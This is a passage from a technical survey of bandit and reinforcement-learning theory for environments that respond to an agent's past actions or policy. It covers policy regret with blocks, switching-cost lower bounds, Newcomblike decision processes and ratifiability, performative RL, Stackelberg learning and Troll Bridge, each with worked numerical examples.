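Arora, Dekel and Tewari therefore study environments with bounded memory, in which the reward depends only on the current action and the m actions before it. For tit-for-tat, m is 1.

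An opponent who looks back only one round may still not qualify. Suppose the opponent cooperates only if both players cooperated in the previous round. If the agent defects once, the opponent defects in the next round, and its own defection then causes it to defect again, so cooperation never returns. Liu and colleagues point out more generally that an early deviation can change later play for far more than m rounds, even when every player has a finite memory. They define a form of regret that can compare the agent with strategies that respond to the history, such as tit-for-tat, and prove that this regret can be sublinear only if both the opponents and the comparison strategy have limited memory.

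### Acting in blocks

An agent that picks at random in every round against tit-for-tat wrongly learns that defecting is better. Defecting gives a reward of 5 half the time and 1 the other half, an average of 3, while cooperating averages 1.5. If the agent repeats each random choice for ten rounds, defecting averages 1.2 and cooperating 2.85, because only the first round of a block depends on the block before it.

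Arora, Dekel and Tewari turn this into a general method that can wrap any bandit algorithm:

1. Get an action from the algorithm.
2. Take that action for τ rounds.
3. Give the algorithm the average reward from the block, as if the block had been a single round, and go back to step 1.

After the first m rounds of a block, the rewards are exactly what they would be if the agent had always taken the block's action. The two kinds of regret can therefore differ by at most m per block, for rewards between 0 and 1. If the algorithm's ordinary regret over J rounds is at most R(J), its policy regret in blocks is at most

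τ·R(T/τ) + mT/τ + τ

The first term is the algorithm's own regret, with each block counting τ times. The second is the carry-over between blocks, and the third covers an unfinished block at the end. Longer blocks reduce the carry-over but leave the algorithm fewer decisions to learn from. For EXP3 with K actions, R(J) is √(7JK ln K), the best block length is of order T^(1/3), and policy regret is at most about

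(m + 1)·(7K ln K)^(1/3)·T^(2/3)

Dividing the payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma by 5 puts them between 0 and 1. Over a million rounds, each block then lasts 47 rounds and the bound is about 43,000, while always defecting earns 400,000 less than always cooperating. Below about 1,200 rounds, the bound is larger than even the loss from always defecting.

The agent does not need to know m, but the theorem applies only once blocks are longer than m. With two actions and m = 100, that takes nearly 10 million rounds. A designer who knows m can have the agent ignore the first m rewards of each block. For linear losses, the case Arora, Dekel and Tewari work out, the bound then grows with m^(1/3) instead of m + 1.

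### Why the rate is T^(2/3)

Arora, Dekel and Tewari left open whether a better method could reduce policy regret to √T. *Bandits with Switching Costs* (Dekel, Ding and colleagues, 2013) proved that no method can in general. The T^(2/3) rate is unavoidable, up to logarithmic factors, even if past actions matter only because the agent loses 1 each time it switches actions.

In their example, the rewards of all actions rise and fall together, and one action is always better by a gap of order T^(−1/3), where T is the number of rounds. An agent that stays with one action sees only the common movement, so it must switch to learn about the gap. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the gap over a million rounds is 0.01, and the agent needs about 10,000 switches to detect it, which brings penalties of 10,000. If it switches much less often, it cannot tell which action is better, and a wrong choice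 loses 0.01 a round, or 10,000 in total.

The common movement has to hide the gap without taking rewards outside the range from 0 to 1. An ordinary random walk, which Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues had used, drifts too far. Dekel and colleagues instead set each round's level by adding noise to the level of an earlier round, whose number they find by changing the last 1 in the current round's binary number to 0. Round 180, for example, traces back through rounds 176, 160 and 128 to the start. Every round is at most about log₂ T noisy steps from the start, so the rewards stay in range.

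The table combines the rates from both papers, leaving out constants and logarithms.

| How the environment uses past actions | Agent sees every action's reward | Agent sees only its own reward |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | √T | √T |
| Charges for each switch | √T | T^(2/3) |
| Responds to the last m actions, with m at least 2 | T^(2/3) | T^(2/3) |
| Responds to the whole history | T | T |

(For an agent that sees every reward, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues prove the lower bound of T^(2/3) with rewards that may drift out of a fixed range.)

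Dekel and colleagues also show that any algorithm with ordinary regret of order √T can be forced to switch actions in almost a constant share of rounds. An algorithm with a good ordinary bound may therefore incur large switching penalties. The problem is much milder if rewards are independent draws from fixed distributions, since an agent then needs only about log log T switches to keep its regret close to √T.

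Gan (2026), in *Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs*, has since found the exact regret rate with switching costs, (T/log T)^(2/3) for a fixed number of actions. Taking one action throughout each block therefore leads to slightly more regret than necessary. Gan's algorithm switches up to four times at random moments within a block and gives more weight to rewards close to a switch, because the common movement has had little time to change there.

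Other assumptions can replace bounded memory or improve the rate. *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* allows unlimited memory but requires the environment's reactions to add up to at most order √T. Arora (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games*, proves policy regret of order √T when the opponent responds to the agent's last m policies by a fixed rule that varies smoothly with them. The agent keeps one policy for a stretch of episodes and ends the stretch early if the data contradict its model. The √T rate is compatible with the T^(2/3) lower bound because that bound relies on rewards that keep drifting, while here the agent can learn the opponent's fixed rule.

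### Testing whole strategies

The agent may want to choose among strategies that respond to events, and not just among single actions. De Farias and Megiddo, in *How to Combine Expert (or Novice) Advice when Actions Impact the Environment*, give a method for this that also repeats each choice, but for longer and longer:

1. In phase i, pick a strategy at random with probability 1/i. Otherwise, pick the one with the highest average reward so far.
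2. Follow it for as many rounds as the number of phases in which the agent has picked it, including this one.
3. Update that strategy's average with the rewards the agent actually received, and go back to step 1.

In the long run, the agent's average reward is at least what each strategy earned while the agent was following it. This holds against any opponent, but a strategy might still have earned more if the agent had followed it from the start. To rule this out, de Farias and Megiddo require the opponent to be "flexible", meaning that the average reward from following a strategy for a long stretch approaches a limit that doesn't depend on what happened before. Tit-for-tat is flexible towards both "always cooperate" and "always defect", so an agent choosing between these two eventually earns about 3 a round.

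In their counterexample, the agent plays against an opponent that has a secret string of s heads and tails. In each round, both players choose heads or tails, and the agent wins if the choices differ. The opponent plays at random for the first s rounds. If the agent's choices in those rounds match the string, the opponent plays tails forever, and the agent can win every time by playing heads. Otherwise, the opponent keeps playing at random. One of the available strategies plays the right string, but the agent has only one attempt and no way to learn which strategy it is. If s is 20 and the agent guesses, its chance of matching the string is about one in a million.

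In their later work, de Farias and Megiddo therefore define a strategy's value as the average it can secure over a long stretch from any history. An agent can meet this standard, but like episodic regret, it does not penalize the agent for earlier mistakes. Suppose an opponent never cooperates again after one defection. Once a defection has occurred, "always cooperate" earns nothing and "always defect" earns 1 a round, so the method guarantees only 1 a round, although cooperating from the start would have earned 3.

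The original exploration schedule is very slow. The agent explores in phase i with probability 1/i, so it explores in only about 14 of the first million phases, and the number of phases needed grows exponentially with the accuracy required. With probability 1/√i, it explores in about 2,000 of them, and the number needed grows only polynomially.

### How quickly an environment must forgive

Ryabko and Hutter (2008), in *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence*, ask what an agent needs when rewards may depend on the whole history in any way. Imagine that B has acted optimally from the start, while A has taken k arbitrary actions and only then finds out how the environment works. The environment is value-stable if, for every history and every ε > 0,

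P(B's reward over the next n rounds − A's reward > d(k, ε) + nε) ≤ φ(n, ε)

where d(k, ε)/k goes to zero as k grows, and the sum of φ(n, ε) over all n is finite. In words, A can catch up with B apart from a loss that grows more slowly than the number of mistakes. Tit-for-tat satisfies this easily, because after any number of defections A loses 3 points in one round and then earns as much as a player who has always cooperated.

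They prove that for any countable list of value-stable environments, there is a policy whose average reward approaches the best possible in every one. The agent acts on its current hypothesis and occasionally tries one that predicts a higher average, until the evidence rules out one of the two. Fast recovery keeps these tests from lowering the long-run average. The theorem gives no rate of convergence, so it is much less informative than the bounds for blocks.

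Slow recovery is not enough for an agent to succeed in every environment. Suppose action a always gives a reward of 1. In one environment, action b always gives 0. In the others, b gives 2 once the agent has taken a at least s times and has taken b more times in a row than it has taken a in total, where s depends on the environment. After taking a 1,000 times, the agent must take b more than 1,000 times in a row to find out whether b gives a reward. Since s could be any number, one test is never conclusive, and the agent has to keep running longer ones. If b never gives a reward, each test lowers the average reward to 1/2 or less, while always taking a would have earned an average of 1. But an agent that stops testing fails in one of the other environments.

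If recovery is always possible but may be slow, Ryabko and Hutter still guarantee that the agent's average reward comes close to the best possible average infinitely often, though it may fall far below it in between.

### An opponent who probes first

Low ordinary regret can also make an agent easy to exploit. *Robust Online Learning with Private Information* (Okumura, 2025) studies a learner who bids repeatedly for something, such as advertising slots. The seller doesn't know the learner's valuation but does know which algorithm the learner uses. Okumura proves that if the algorithm has sublinear ordinary regret against every sequence of the seller's moves, the seller can eventually take almost the whole surplus.

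Suppose an advertiser values a slot at 40 cents, and the seller knows only that the value is 20, 30 or 40. The seller holds the price at 35 for a while. The advertiser's low-regret algorithm must eventually buy at that price if the value is 40 and decline if it is lower, so the seller learns the value from its behaviour. The seller then charges 39 for the remaining rounds. The advertiser keeps 1 cent per slot and has little regret, since buying is the best response to a recorded price of 39.

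Algorithms designed for fixed reward distributions are no safer. Okumura shows that a seller can exploit UCB if there are more possible bids than possible valuations. Okumura also shows that a seller can exploit two simpler methods, which explore first and then settle on one action, simply by waiting until exploration is over.

Okumura's remedy, Explore-Exploit-Punish, tries each action for a set period and records confidence intervals for what the action delivers and costs. It then stays with the best action, but permanently stops buying if later results are inconsistent with the early intervals. Over a million rounds, the seller could keep the average price 10 cents above the top of the early interval for at most about 2,800 rounds. The algorithm still has sublinear regret when the seller's behaviour follows a fixed distribution. By Okumura's theorem, it cannot also have sublinear ordinary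 regret against every sequence of moves.

### Finding the dependence in a log of play

The typical sign that rewards depend on past actions is low ordinary regret together with a low average reward. In a game with known payoffs, a designer can compute that regret from the opponent's recorded moves, but a designer who looks only at regret will conclude that the agent has learned well.

A more direct test is to group each action's rewards by the action that came before. In a log of random play against tit-for-tat, defecting earns a reward of 5 after cooperation and 1 after defection. If rewards didn't depend on past actions, the two averages would differ only by noise. Testing for longer memories requires grouping by the last m actions, which makes 1,024 groups for two actions and m = 10. Repeating the same action in blocks requires less data. If rewards change at the start of each block and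 then level off, the number of steps before they level off is an estimate of m.

Both tests work only if the agent's behaviour varies. Once an agent has settled on defecting, its log contains little except defections with a reward of 1, and an environment that gives a reward of 1 for every action would produce the same log.

With an opponent like Okumura's seller, rewards for the action the agent has settled on instead start to fall soon after exploration ends. Ordinary drift can cause the same drop. To tell the two apart, the designer can start a second copy of the agent later, provided that the opponent treats it as a new player. Drift lowers both copies' rewards at the same time, whereas an opponent who waits for the agent to settle lowers each copy's rewards soon after that copy stops exploring.

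If the first action fixes all later rewards, the designer can't detect the loss from a single log, because every action in that run gives the same reward from the second round on. They have to compare separate runs that begin with different actions.

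## Checking whether the environment reads the agent's policy

An environment can respond to an agent's policy before the agent has acted. For example, drivers may know that a certain model of automated car rarely takes risks, and cut in front of one they have never encountered. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) uses this example to show how an ordinary experiment can mislead. Suppose the car chooses at random each day between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers don't know which it chose, so they treat it the same either way, and careful driving probably does better because it causes fewer accidents. If the company then makes all its cars careful, drivers learn this and start to bully them. Trips take much longer, and some of the safety benefit disappears. The experiment gives a poor estimate of how well an always-careful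 policy does, because it tested careful driving only when other drivers couldn't predict it.

### Rewards that depend on probabilities

Bell and colleagues model such cases as Newcomblike decision processes, which are MDPs whose rewards and transitions depend on the state, the action, and the policy, meaning the probabilities with which the agent chooses its actions. The process is continuous if small changes in these probabilities change the rewards and transitions only slightly. Bell and colleagues expect continuity to be realistic, because even an observer with the agent's source code may have to estimate the probabilities by sampling.

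The name comes from Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. A player can take either an opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both the opaque box and a transparent box containing $1,000 ("two-boxing"). Before the player chooses, a predictor puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expects one-boxing, and nothing if it expects two-boxing.

In the version that Bell and colleagues study, the predictor knows the probability p that the agent will one-box. The opaque box contains 10 with probability p and nothing otherwise, and the transparent box always contains 5. On average:

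- One-boxing earns 10p.
- Two-boxing earns 10p + 5.
- The policy as a whole earns p·10p + (1 − p)(10p + 5) = 5 + 5p.

An agent that always one-boxes earns 10 a round and one that always two-boxes earns 5, even though two-boxing looks better by 5 at any fixed p.

Suppose an epsilon-greedy agent with ε at 0.1 currently prefers two-boxing, so that p is 0.05. One-boxing then earns 0.5 on average, and two-boxing earns 5.5. Further trials only make these estimates more precise. The agent earns 5.25 a round, which is 4.75 less than the best policy, and the loss approaches 5 as ε shrinks to 0. Its regret therefore grows linearly no matter how often it tries both actions. The UCB1 proof requires each action's mean reward to be fixed, but here the means change with the agent's action probabilities.

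A designer who logs the agent's action probabilities can check whether the reward for an action depends on them. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxing earns an average of 0.5 in rounds where the agent one-boxes with probability 0.05, and 5 in rounds where that probability is 0.5. Drift in the environment could produce the same pattern, so the designer should change the probabilities at randomly chosen times. An environment that reads the policy directly responds in the first round after a change, while one that observes only actions takes longer to respond. Drivers who learn a car's habits by watching it respond in this slower way, and the tests for dependence on past actions also work for them.

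None of this arises if the predictor guesses the action itself with a fixed accuracy and the agent can't randomise unpredictably. Bell and colleagues point out that an ordinary MDP can then describe the problem. With Nozick's payoffs and 90% accuracy, one-boxing averages $900,000 and two-boxing $101,000, and any standard bandit algorithm can learn the difference. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) reports that unmodified learning algorithms reached the choice with the highest expected utility in Newcomb's problem.

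### Where a learner can settle

A ratifiable policy takes only actions that are best given that the agent follows that policy. Bell and colleagues prove that if a value-based learner converges to a policy at all, that policy is ratifiable. A value-based learner estimates what each action is worth in each state and increasingly takes the action with the highest estimate. The theorem also requires that if the policy converges, the estimates converge to the true values under the limiting policy. Common methods such as Q-learning and SARSA satisfy this in continuous processes, provided that they keep trying every action and use suitable learning rates. The argument is short:

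1. Suppose the policy converges to π, and π takes action a with positive probability although action b is better for an agent that follows π.
2. The estimates become accurate, so b eventually looks better than a by a fixed margin.
3. The agent increasingly takes only the actions that look best, so the probability of a goes to zero. This contradicts step 1.

The only ratifiable policy in Newcomb's problem is to two-box every time, so these learners cannot converge to the best policy.

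If the agent stops exploring, a weaker condition applies. The actions it still takes must be equally good under the limiting policy, but actions it has abandoned may be better. An agent that always one-boxes meets this condition, so it may keep earning 10 a round because it no longer tries two-boxing.

Bell and colleagues use Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to show that every continuous process has at least one ratifiable policy. A discontinuous process may have none. In the Death in Damascus problem, a traveller can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death has predicted the traveller's policy and already gone to one of the two cities. If the traveller stays with probability q, staying earns 10(1 − q) on average and fleeing earns 10q. Choosing each city half the time is the only ratifiable policy and also the best, earning 5 a round. Always choosing the same city earns nothing.

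Now suppose Death always goes to the likelier city, and to Damascus if the two are equally likely. If q is at least 1/2, only fleeing is best, so a ratifiable policy would need q = 0. If q is below 1/2, only staying is best, so it would need q = 1. Each requirement contradicts the assumed range of q, so no policy is ratifiable.

A process can also have several ratifiable policies of very different quality. In the Coordination Game, the agent plays against an opponent who draws actions from the agent's policy. Each gets 2 if both choose a, 1 if both choose b, and nothing if they differ. If the agent chooses a with probability x, then a earns 2x on average and b earns 1 − x, so a earns more only when x is above 1/3. Always choosing a, always choosing b, and choosing a exactly a third of the time are all ratifiable. An epsilon-greedy agent that prefers b would need an ε above 2/3 for a to earn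 more than b on average.

### Learners that never settle

An epsilon-greedy agent that keeps exploring cannot converge in Death in Damascus. The only policy it could converge to is an even mix of the cities, but at any moment it puts nearly all its probability on one of them.

A softmax agent can mix its actions evenly. It chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q/β), where Q is the action's estimated value and β is a "temperature" that falls over time. Bell and colleagues tested this agent on a variant in which being caught in Aleppo still earns 5. The only ratifiable policy, which is also the best one, is then to flee with probability 2/3. This policy earns 6.67, while always fleeing earns 5. They set the temperature in round n to n^(−α) and counted the runs in which the estimate for Aleppo was at least 5.5 after 5,000 rounds, making at least 20,000 runs for each value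 of α. The agent converged reliably when α was small enough, which means that the temperature fell slowly.

Slow cooling does not always help. In the Repellor Problem, the agent has three actions, and action i has an expected reward of

π(a_{i+1}) + 4·13³·π(a_i)·(π(a₁) − 1/4)(π(a₂) − 1/4)(π(a₃) − 1/4)

where action 1 follows action 3, and the second term counts only if all three probabilities are at least 1/4. The even mix is the only ratifiable policy. But near it, the second term is about 5 times the action's own probability. If a₁ becomes slightly more likely, its reward goes up and the rewards of the other two go down, so the agent takes a₁ still more often. Bell and colleagues prove that a slowly cooling softmax agent with the same learning rate for all actions almost surely never converges.

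They suspect, but have not proved, the same of a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the opponent uses the agent's own probabilities, a win scores 1 and a loss scores −10. In five runs each, a softmax agent did not settle, and an epsilon-greedy agent with ε at 0.01 kept switching between actions at longer and longer intervals.

An agent can do better here by not converging. The even mix is ratifiable but earns −3 a round, because the agent loses as often as it wins. An agent that nearly always plays rock mostly draws. With ε at 0.01, the switching agent loses less than 0.1 a round on average.

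### When only the frequencies converge

Even if the policy keeps changing, the share of rounds in which the agent takes each action may approach a limit. Bell and colleagues prove what such limits must look like for one-state problems and agents whose exploration rate goes to zero. Let q_a(b) be the expected reward of action b when the agent's policy is "always a". If the frequencies converge, then:

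- Every action that keeps a positive share of the rounds has the same value U when the agent always takes it, so q_a(a) = U.
- If several actions keep a positive share, then for each such action a, some other action b has q_a(b) ≥ q_a(a). Otherwise, the agent could stay with a forever.
- Suppose b's share goes to zero, although the agent keeps trying it, almost always at times when it mainly takes the frequent actions. Then either q_a(b) ≤ U for some frequent action a, or q_b(b) < U.

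In Newcomb's problem, these conditions allow an agent to settle into either two-boxing or one-boxing in nearly every round, even if its policy never converges. An epsilon-greedy agent that tracks average rewards may start by one-boxing. Its occasional trials of two-boxing earn about 15 each, which soon makes two-boxing look better. After the agent switches, the predictor responds, and two-boxing earns only about 5. The average for two-boxing drops, and the agent returns to one-boxing. With ε at 0.1, the averages balance when one-boxing looks best in about 94% of rounds, and the agent earns about 9.5 a round. The theorem about ratifiable policies does not rule this out, because the agent's policy never converges. An agent that starts by two-boxing will probably be stuck at 5.25 a round, so early luck can determine how large the loss is.

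UCB does better still if the predictor knows the agent's probabilities in the current round. UCB randomises only to break ties, so the predictor sees p = 1 or p = 0. One-boxing then always earns 10 and two-boxing always earns 5. With rewards rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the usual UCB1 bound holds against the best single action, which here is also the best policy. In Death in Damascus, the same predictability means that UCB earns nothing and has a regret of 5 a round.

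An epsilon-greedy agent can do almost as badly there even when its log matches the best policy's, with each city visited in half of all rounds. Death reads the agent's probabilities in each round. With ε at 0.1, these are 95% for one city and 5% for the other, so the agent earns only 0.95 a round.

UCB's success in Newcomb's problem depends on the predictor noticing each trial. Drivers who know only a car's general habits would respond to a UCB trial as they would on any other day, so the comparison would be misleading again.

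### Ratifiable policies and best policies

Philosophers disagree about whether a rational choice must be ratifiable. Those who think so can point out that the boxes are already full or empty when the player acts, and that two-boxing gains 5 either way. Ratifiability also matches standards in game theory. If the opponent in a zero-sum game sees the agent's policy and responds as well as possible, a ratifiable policy must maximize the agent's guaranteed payoff. In a symmetric game against an opponent with the same policy, the ratifiable policies are exactly those that form a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player gains by deviating alone.

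A ratifiable policy can earn far less than the best one. Bell and colleagues give an example with two actions in which a₁ always earns 1 more than a₂, and both lose 100(p − 1/2)², where p is the probability of a₁. The best policy takes a₁ with probability 0.505. The only ratifiable policy always takes a₁, so it earns the extra 1 but loses 25.

| Problem | Ratifiable policies and their reward per round | Best policy and its reward per round |
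|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Two-box: 5 | One-box: 10 |
| Death in Damascus | Even mix: 5 | Even mix: 5 |
| Coordination Game | Always a: 2; always b: 1; a with probability 1/3: 0.67 | Always a: 2 |
| Rock-paper-scissors with costly losses | Even mix: −3 | Any single action: 0 |
| Penalty for leaving the even mix | Always a₁: −24 | a₁ with probability 0.505: 0.5025 |

The best policy is the right comparison for judging a regret bound, because the designer chooses a policy and the environment's response is one of the effects of that choice. Ratifiability holds this response fixed while comparing actions, much as ordinary regret holds the opponent's past moves fixed. That comparison is appropriate only if the agent can deviate without the environment detecting it. Ratifiability is still useful for prediction, because a value-based learner that keeps exploring will eventually move away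 from a policy that isn't ratifiable.

### Environments that simulate the agent

The environment may respond to what the agent would do in a situation that never occurs. In *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021) built 25 environments that run a copy of the agent to determine what it would do. Newcomblike decision processes are a special case because they can test only how the agent would respond to a different latest observation. The more general environments can test its response to an entirely made-up history.

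In their Tempting Button environment, the agent sees a button in a quarter of all turns. Pushing it earns 1 and ignoring it loses 1. In the other turns, the environment asks a copy of the agent what it would do if there were a button. The real agent loses 1 if the copy would push, and earns 1 if it wouldn't, whatever the real agent does in that turn. An agent that pushes with probability p therefore earns

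0.25(2p − 1) + 0.75(1 − 2p) = 0.5 − p

per turn. Whenever there is a button, pushing it is better by 2, yet the best policy is never to push.

Alexander and colleagues ran four standard learning algorithms for 100,000 steps, with five random seeds each. Q-learning averaged −0.45 per turn, DQN −0.47, A2C −0.50 and PPO −0.24. The first three scores are close to that of an agent that always pushes. PPO's score matches that of an agent that pushes about 74% of the time.

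Alexander and colleagues also tested a modification called a reality check. The modified agent examines its history, and if it finds an action that it would not have taken, it repeats one fixed action from then on. The agent never finds such an action in real play, so the check changes its behavior only in some simulations. Across all 25 environments and their versions with reversed rewards, the check raised PPO's average from 0.07 to 0.33 and DQN's from 0.52 to 0.61, with smaller gains for Q-learning and A2C. This is weak evidence that the check is a general remedy. Alexander and colleagues acknowledge that one could design environments in which it does harm, and a very simple agent, which takes the first action not yet punished after the same observation, scored 0.76 without it.

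### Searching over policies

The direct remedy is to estimate the value of whole policies. In Newcomb's problem, the agent could commit to one-boxing for a stretch of rounds, then to two-boxing for another, and compare the averages, 10 and 5. *Doing what has worked well in the past* (Oesterheld, 2018) shows that an agent that repeats whatever has gone well follows evidential decision theory, which judges a choice by the outcome expected given that the agent makes it. This theory favours one-boxing in Newcomb's problem. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent that plans for the worst case also finds the best policy in Newcomb's problem ("Planning for the worst case over a set of environments").

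The main difficulty with testing whole policies is how many there are. With ten states and two actions, a value-based learner needs 20 estimates. An agent that tries every policy whose probabilities are multiples of 0.1 has 11¹⁰, or about 26 billion, to test. Each test also has to last until the environment has responded, and the environment must treat the policy under test as the agent's real one. If drivers respond only to the mix of policies a company is testing, the company has the same problem as in the experiment with random days.

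The search is more manageable if there is a limit on how sharply the environment responds. *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback* (Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) studies predictive models that change what they predict, such as travel-time estimates that redirect traffic. Its regret measure compares each deployed model with the best one, evaluating each on the data it causes. One approach treats every model as a bandit arm and assumes a limit on how fast performance changes between similar models. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) explains that this limit allows guesses about untried models. Regret over T rounds is then of order T^((d+1)/(d+2)), ignoring logarithms, where d is at most the number of parameters and is smaller if few models are nearly optimal. For a million rounds, this expression is 10,000 when d = 1 and about 316,000 when d = 10.

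Jagadeesan and colleagues improve on this by using the data more fully. Once a company has seen the traffic that one model causes, it can calculate how any other model would have predicted the same traffic. It only has to learn how the traffic would change. Their regret bound is of order

√T + T^((d+1)/(d+2))·s^(d/(d+2))

where s measures how strongly the choice of model shifts the data and how much the loss depends on that shift. If models hardly affect the data, regret is close to √T, however many parameters they have.

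With many states, exploring all policies is impractical, but an agent can try small changes to its current one. Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, do this as follows:

1. Choose random directions in which to change the action probabilities.
2. For each direction, deploy a policy slightly to one side of the current one and another slightly to the other side. Measure what each earns in the environment it produces.
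3. Use the differences to estimate which change raises the reward fastest, move the policy a small step that way, and go back to step 1.

This was the first method proven to get arbitrarily close to the best policy in polynomial time. It needs about 1/δ⁴ policy evaluations to come within δ of the best value, which is 100 million for δ = 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithms. The environment has to respond smoothly, and every policy has to visit every state often enough. The agent also maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness, which must be large compared with the environment's response. When the response is strong, the policy that is best with the bonus may therefore earn noticeably less reward than the best policy without it.

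### Stable policies in performative reinforcement learning

Most work on reinforcement learning in environments that respond to the agent's policy aims for less than optimality. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) lets each policy π produce its own MDP, M(π). A performatively optimal policy has the highest return when every policy is evaluated in the MDP it produces. A policy π is performatively stable if no other policy has a higher return in M(π), so stability is close to ratifiability.

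They show the difference with one state and two actions. If the agent takes a with probability θ, a earns 1/2 − kθ and b earns 1/2 + kθ, for some k below 1/4. Always taking b is stable and earns 1/2 per round. Taking a with probability 1/4 earns 1/2 + k/8 per round, because the extra reward from b exceeds the loss on a.

A natural way to find a stable policy is repeated retraining. The agent finds the best policy for the current MDP, deploys it, and repeats the process on the resulting MDP. Mandal and colleagues prove that this converges if the objective includes a penalty that is strong enough relative to the environment's sensitivity. The required penalty grows with 1/(1 − γ)⁴, where γ is the discount factor, so planning ten times further ahead can multiply it by 10,000. *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (2024) bounds the distance between stable and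 optimal policies, so retraining may be good enough when the environment responds only weakly. But Jagadeesan and colleagues point out that, for predictive models, a method that converges to a stable point does not in general have sublinear regret against the optimal point.

Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, removes the assumption about sensitivity by letting the agent draw a policy at random from a mixture for each episode. The result depends on how one measures stability:

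- Local stability compares actions in the states that the agent itself visits. A standard method that shifts probability towards better-looking actions brings the possible gain from deviating down to order 1/√T, even if the environment responds abruptly.
- Global stability compares the agent with any other policy, including one that visits different states. Mandal gives an example in which a mixture is perfectly stable locally, but every mixture has a global gap above some fixed constant.

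If the transition probabilities can vary only within a range ε_P, the global gap falls to a floor of order γε_P/(1 − γ)³. Mandal also proves that no algorithm that learns only from its own trajectories can get below order γε_P/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 and ε_P = 0.01, these floors are 9 and 0.09, leaving out constants. Since the highest possible value is 10, the upper figure guarantees almost nothing.

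Both measures of stability hold the environment fixed when comparing the agent's policy with another. An agent that always two-boxes in Newcomb's problem is therefore perfectly stable in both senses, even though its regret is 5 per round. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) covers environments that respond to the agent and also drift on their own. It gives separate regret bounds against the moving stable point and the moving optimum, and both depend on how far these points move. Stability is not enough here either, because only the bound against the optimum limits how much the agent loses by not using the best model.

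Results for Stackelberg games do measure regret against the best policy. In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to action probabilities, and a follower sees them and responds in its own interest. For example, the leader might be a security service that commits to random patrols, and the followers might be attackers with different targets. *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types* (Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the leader knows neither the followers' payoffs nor how common each type of follower is. If the leader sees only the follower's action, some games with only a few actions and types have regret at least of order 2^(2L) over a similar number of rounds, where L is the number of bits needed to write down a payoff. For 32-bit payoffs, that is 2⁶⁴. In these games, the leader earns something only inside a tiny region of possible commitments,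 and nothing it sees outside that region shows where the region is.

If the leader also learns the follower's type after each round, regret falls to order √T, ignoring logarithms and other factors. The algorithm estimates how common each type is, works out how the common types respond to different commitments, discards clearly poor commitments, and repeats this with greater precision. *Learning to Play Multi-Follower Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (2025) proves that, in general, regret cannot grow more slowly than √T. The other factors can still be very large, because regret unavoidably grows exponentially with the number of the leader's actions, even with only one type of follower.

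## Checking whether the environment penalises exploration itself

An environment can reward the same action differently depending on why the agent took it. The standard example is Troll Bridge, which Appel discusses in *Musings on Exploration*. In each round, an agent can stay on its side of a river and earn 0.5, or cross a bridge and earn 1. But if the agent crosses on an exploration step, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent earns 0. The problem began as a puzzle about agents that reason by formal proof (see "Checking whether the agent reasons about its own choice"), but learners that don't use proofs also fail at it.

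### Two learners at the same bridge

Take an epsilon-greedy agent with ε at 0.1 that tosses a coin between crossing and staying on its exploration steps. Suppose it is wary, meaning that it starts out expecting crossing to be bad. It then crosses only when it explores, in 5% of rounds, and each of those crossings earns 0. It never sees a crossing succeed, and it averages

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.475

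per round. A confident learner, which starts out expecting crossing to be good, crosses deliberately in 90% of rounds and averages

0.9 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.925

The confident learner also sees crossings fail, but only about one in 19, so its estimate for crossing settles near 0.95.

Always crossing deliberately earns 1 per round, so the wary learner has a regret of 0.525 per round and the confident learner 0.075. Lowering ε towards zero removes nearly all of the confident learner's regret but leaves the wary learner with a regret of 0.5 per round. The greedy agent with the two slot machines got stuck because it stopped trying the better machine, whereas the wary learner stays stuck even though it keeps trying the better action forever.

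### What a random trial measures

Crossing has a mean reward of 1 when it is deliberate and 0 when it is exploratory, so there is no single mean, which the UCB1 proof requires. The agent's average mixes the two in proportions that depend on what it already prefers, which is why one learner estimates 0 and the other 0.95 for the same bridge. As in Newcomb's problem, more trials only make the estimate more precise, and the wary learner is estimating the reward for exploratory crossings.

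An environment that penalises exploration itself undermines the usual reason for trusting randomised trials. Assigning a treatment by coin toss removes the influence of whatever would otherwise have led people to choose it. But the result predicts the reward from a deliberate choice only if the reward doesn't depend on how the choice was made.

Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, in *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders*, give an example without a troll. A casino has two slot machines that can sense whether a player is drunk. Drunkenness and blinking lights together determine which machine a player is drawn to, and the casino sets that machine to pay less. Players who follow their inclination win 15% of the time. State inspectors, who must check that the machines pay out at least 30% of the time, assign players to machines at random and find that both pay out 30% of the time. Epsilon-greedy, UCB1,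 Thompson sampling and EXP3 all do no better here than choosing at random, because the two machines look equally good. A player who always goes against their inclination wins 45% of the time.

A designer can look for this kind of dependence by having the agent record which rounds were exploratory, then comparing an action's average reward in those rounds with its average when the agent chose it deliberately. The comparison should cover similar situations, since an agent deliberately takes an action mostly where that action looks good. In the confident learner's log, deliberate crossings earn 1 and exploratory ones earn 0. The wary learner's log contains no deliberate crossings, so it looks the same as the log of an agent whose bridge always collapses. To tell these cases apart, the designer would have to run a second copy that starts with a high estimate for crossing.

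### Penalising exploration that uses no coin

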